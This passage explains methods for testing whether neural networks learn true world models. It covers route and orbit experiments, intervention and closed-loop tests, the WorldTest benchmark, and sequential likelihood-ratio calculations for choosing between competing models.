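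The distinction test takes two states and finds the shortest continuations that are legal from only one of them. For example, a driver might be able to go east from either of two corners, but go east a second time from only one. Recall is the share of these real differences that the network reproduces, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
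|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random walks distinguished different places almost perfectly, but about half the time it treated a single place as two when it arrived by different routes. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map that best fitted the network's directions, some streets ran in impossible directions and others passed over neighbouring streets.

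These errors mattered when journeys included detours. With no detours, the network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its journeys legally. When the researchers gave each turn a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, it completed 69%, and with a 10% chance it completed 8%. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% when they replaced half its turns.

The fragile networks made coverage errors because the shortest routes rarely include a wrong turn and its consequences. The third network was also much larger than the first and had about 30 times as many examples. Size is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the second network was as large as the third and had about ten times as many examples as the first, but did no better than the first. All three networks learned only by observation, so the comparison also shows how much a learner can gain from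 more varied recordings.

### A model that predicts orbits without Newton's laws

A network can be right for the wrong reasons, and this may show only when it has to learn something new. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on how a trained network generalises from a few new examples.

In a simple version, a counter moves left and right along a line of five squares, and a network learns to predict its legal moves. The researchers then label each square 0 or 1 at random. They train the network a little further on some sequences of moves, each paired with the label of the square where the counter ends. If the network tracks the counter's position, it should give the same label to any two new sequences that end on the same square. Over many random labellings, it should also often give different labels to sequences that end on different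 squares.

One of the networks tested was a transformer, the type used in most language models. It always predicted legal moves, but on a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored only 0.48 for treating the same square the same way and 0.68 for telling squares apart.

Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to a transformer trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's next position depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The researchers made 100 small sets of examples whose answers were simple functions of these quantities, and trained the network further on each set. They compared its answers with those of a model that received the quantities directly. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states,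 and different answers for orbits in similar states.

They also trained it to predict the force of gravity between a planet and its sun. By Newton's law this is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A program then searched for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. For five samples of solar systems it found five different formulas, all wrong. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not involve distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true quantities.

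These odd formulas show that no simple law fits the network's predictions, but they are probably not rules that the network follows. Missing information may also explain part of the failure. Calculating the force on a planet requires its mass, but a planet much lighter than its sun follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. Along a single orbit, however, the mass is constant and the force depends only on distance. The network's force predictions were poor even for planets in our own solar system, after it had been given 1% of the true values.

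Networks trained on the board game Othello gave a clue to what such models learn instead. When Vafa and colleagues trained these networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced boards with pieces in the wrong places but the same legal moves as the real board. This is a neglect error, because the networks' original training rewarded only details that affect the next move.

The taxi and orbit tests require researchers to know the true states in advance, so they are most useful in games, simulations and mapped cities. They also can't detect a confounding error. A model could track the button and the lamp perfectly and still wrongly predict what would happen if someone pressed the button on tails.

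### Changing one thing at a time

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three claims people make about models. A plausible model preserves the structure that matters for a task. A controllable model also predicts how interventions change that structure, and an actionable one measurably improves decisions or learning.

To test whether a model is controllable, researchers can start twice from the same state, change one thing, and compare the real difference in outcomes with the predicted one. Suppose a robot pushes a cup 10 cm to the left in one run and 10 cm to the right in another, with a lamp nearby. The cup's final positions differ by 20 cm, and the lamp's are the same. A model that predicts a 2 cm difference for the cup has missed most of the push's effect. A model that predicts 20 cm for the cup but also 5 cm for the lamp has wrongly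 linked the push to the lamp. Scoring only the cup would miss this second error, so researchers also need to score what should stay the same, as CausalCascade and What-If World do for video models.

Real starting states never match exactly, so researchers have to run each version repeatedly and compare the averages. They should also choose the version for each run at random, to avoid confounding.

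They can check the set-up with a placebo test, which *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* describes as looking for an association that should be absent if the design's assumptions hold. They could toss the coin but leave the cup alone. If the cup's final position still depended on the coin, something would be wrong with the experiment.

This method cannot reveal a calibration error that shifts both runs equally, because subtracting one run from the other cancels the shift. It can reveal other errors only for the changes researchers make and the details they measure.

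### Letting the model guide action

In a closed-loop test, the model's predictions guide actions and the model receives the results. Such a test can reveal errors that an average score hides, because a planner tends to choose the actions that the model overrates. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that would each succeed half the time. The model's estimates are right on average, but their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The highest estimate will then be about 75%, but the plan it belongs to will still succeed only half the time. Yu and colleagues recommend measuring this gap between expected and actual results. They also note that many models predict well from real observations but much worse when continuing from their own predictions.

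A robot can succeed in a closed loop even if its model is inaccurate. With a crooked camera, it may still grasp a cup by moving its gripper until the camera shows that the gripper has reached the cup. Researchers can look for such errors by recording where the model predicts the gripper will go before each movement begins and comparing that with where it goes. They can also straighten the camera and look for aftereffects like those in people who have just taken off prism glasses.

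*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol called WorldTest that separates learning from testing. The learner first explores an environment without any reward, and can restart it at any time. It then has to complete a task in a modified version of that environment. The score depends only on what the learner does, so people and programs can take the same test.

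Their benchmark, AutumnBench, applies the protocol to 43 small grid worlds, such as simple video games and a simulation of plant growth. Each has three tasks. In one, the learner picks the missing part of a picture from six options. In another, it reports when one of the world's rules changes. In the third, it plans a series of actions to produce a given pattern.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The human score was higher than the models' scores in every world and on every type of task. The human score was a demanding standard because, for each problem, the researchers used the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores to allow for those who made little effort, while each model had one attempt. The models date from 2025, so their scores do not show how well current models would do.

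Restarting and waiting each made up about 12.5% of the different actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7% for every model. After a restart, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is a good way to find out whether one change makes a difference. The models often kept to a rule they had inferred even when the test contradicted it. Warrier and colleagues do not claim that restarting caused the higher scores, which would take a further experiment to show.

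In WorldTest, the learner acts while it explores, so the test does not measure learning by observation alone. Researchers could adapt it by replacing the exploration with recordings of someone else exploring.

### Choosing a test

When two models fit the same recordings, *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (Takahashi, 2026) suggests looking for the observation or intervention on which their predictions differ most. Suppose models A and B agree on every recording, but A gives a certain action an 80% chance of success and B gives it 50%. If someone then carries out the action repeatedly, each success multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each failure by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

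Taking logarithms turns these multiplications into additions, so it is possible to calculate the average progress per trial. If A is right, 80% of trials succeed, and the expected log-likelihood ratio is

0.8 ln(1.6) + 0.2 ln(0.4) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193

If the two models were equally likely at first, the log odds must reach ln(20) = 3.00 for the odds to be 20 to 1. Dividing 3.00 by 0.193 gives 15.5, so this takes about 16 trials on average. If B is right, the log odds move towards B by an average of 0.223 per trial, so it takes 13 or 14 trials.

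Individual runs vary a lot. Thirteen successes in 16 trials give odds of 29 to 1, but 12 successes give only 7 to 1. If A is right, a run of 16 trials reaches 20 to 1 only about 60% of the time. It is better to continue until the odds reach 20 to 1 in either direction.

The number of trials needed depends heavily on the action chosen. If the models predicted a 60% and a 50% chance of success for another action, it would take about 149 trials to reach the same odds when A is right. The action with the largest gap between predictions is not always the best choice. Suppose A predicts a 25% chance of success for a third action and B predicts 1%. The gap is 24 points instead of 30, but five trials are enough on average if A is right, because a single success multiplies the odds by 25. Unlike the plain difference between predictions, the expected log-likelihood ratio accounts for this.

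Comparing two models cannot reveal an error they share. If the first action's true success rate is 66%, the odds will rise and fall without favouring either model for long. Researchers should therefore also check whether the success rate fits the better model.

### False alarms

If B is right, a lucky run of successes could still push the odds to 20 to 1 in favour of A, but the chance of this is at most 5%, even if researchers check the odds after every trial. When B is right, half the trials succeed, so each trial multiplies the odds by 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1 on average. The odds then behave like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with one coin and cannot borrow will reach 20 coins at most one time in 20.

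An ordinary significance test does not give this protection. If researchers run one at the 5% level after every trial and stop at the first significant result, they will raise false alarms much more often than 5% of the time.

Testing many predictions also produces false alarms. If a model is right about 100 actions and researchers test each at the 5% level, they should expect about five false alarms. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, they can demand odds of 2,000 to 1 for each action. Detecting a real difference like the one between A and B then takes about 39 trials instead of 16, since ln(2,000) = 7.6. Cornish and colleagues applied a similar correction to their 1,442 comparisons with upper and lower bounds. With a stricter standard, however, researchers miss more small errors.

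### When intervening is unsafe

Some interventions are too dangerous to carry out just to test a model, but researchers can sometimes find cases where the same change happened for an unrelated reason. For example, if a hospital runs out of a drug because of a fire at the factory, its patients go without the drug for a reason that has nothing to do with their health. Comparing them with earlier patients is less open to confounding than comparing patients whose doctors chose different treatments, provided nothing else changed at the same time.

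Researchers can also test on a replaceable stand-in, such as a crash-test dummy, or try a gentler version of the action, but the results may not hold for the real subject or the full action. For example, gentle braking on a dry road does not show what hard braking does on ice. Simulator results may not hold either, because the simulator's predictions about the action may be wrong. But a simulator can still help researchers decide which real test would be most informative.

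When the possible harm is small, researchers can weigh it against what they would learn from a test. Suppose an established method works 60% of the time, and they consider replacing it with the action that A and B disagree about. If B is right, the new action works 50% of the time, so a test of about 13 trials would lead to one or two extra failures. If A is right, the new action works 80% of the time, and every later use benefits from the higher success rate. The test is worthwhile for a bakery trying a new recipe, but a surgeon would need much stronger reasons before the first trial.

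If no test is acceptable, the people in charge have to choose while the models still disagree. If A and B are equally likely to be right, the new action has a 65% chance of success, compared with 60% for the established method. But if B is right, the new action's chance is only 50%. Someone who will make the choice many times and can tolerate the failures might choose the new action. Where a failure could kill, it is safer to keep the established method, because its success rate does not depend on which model is right.
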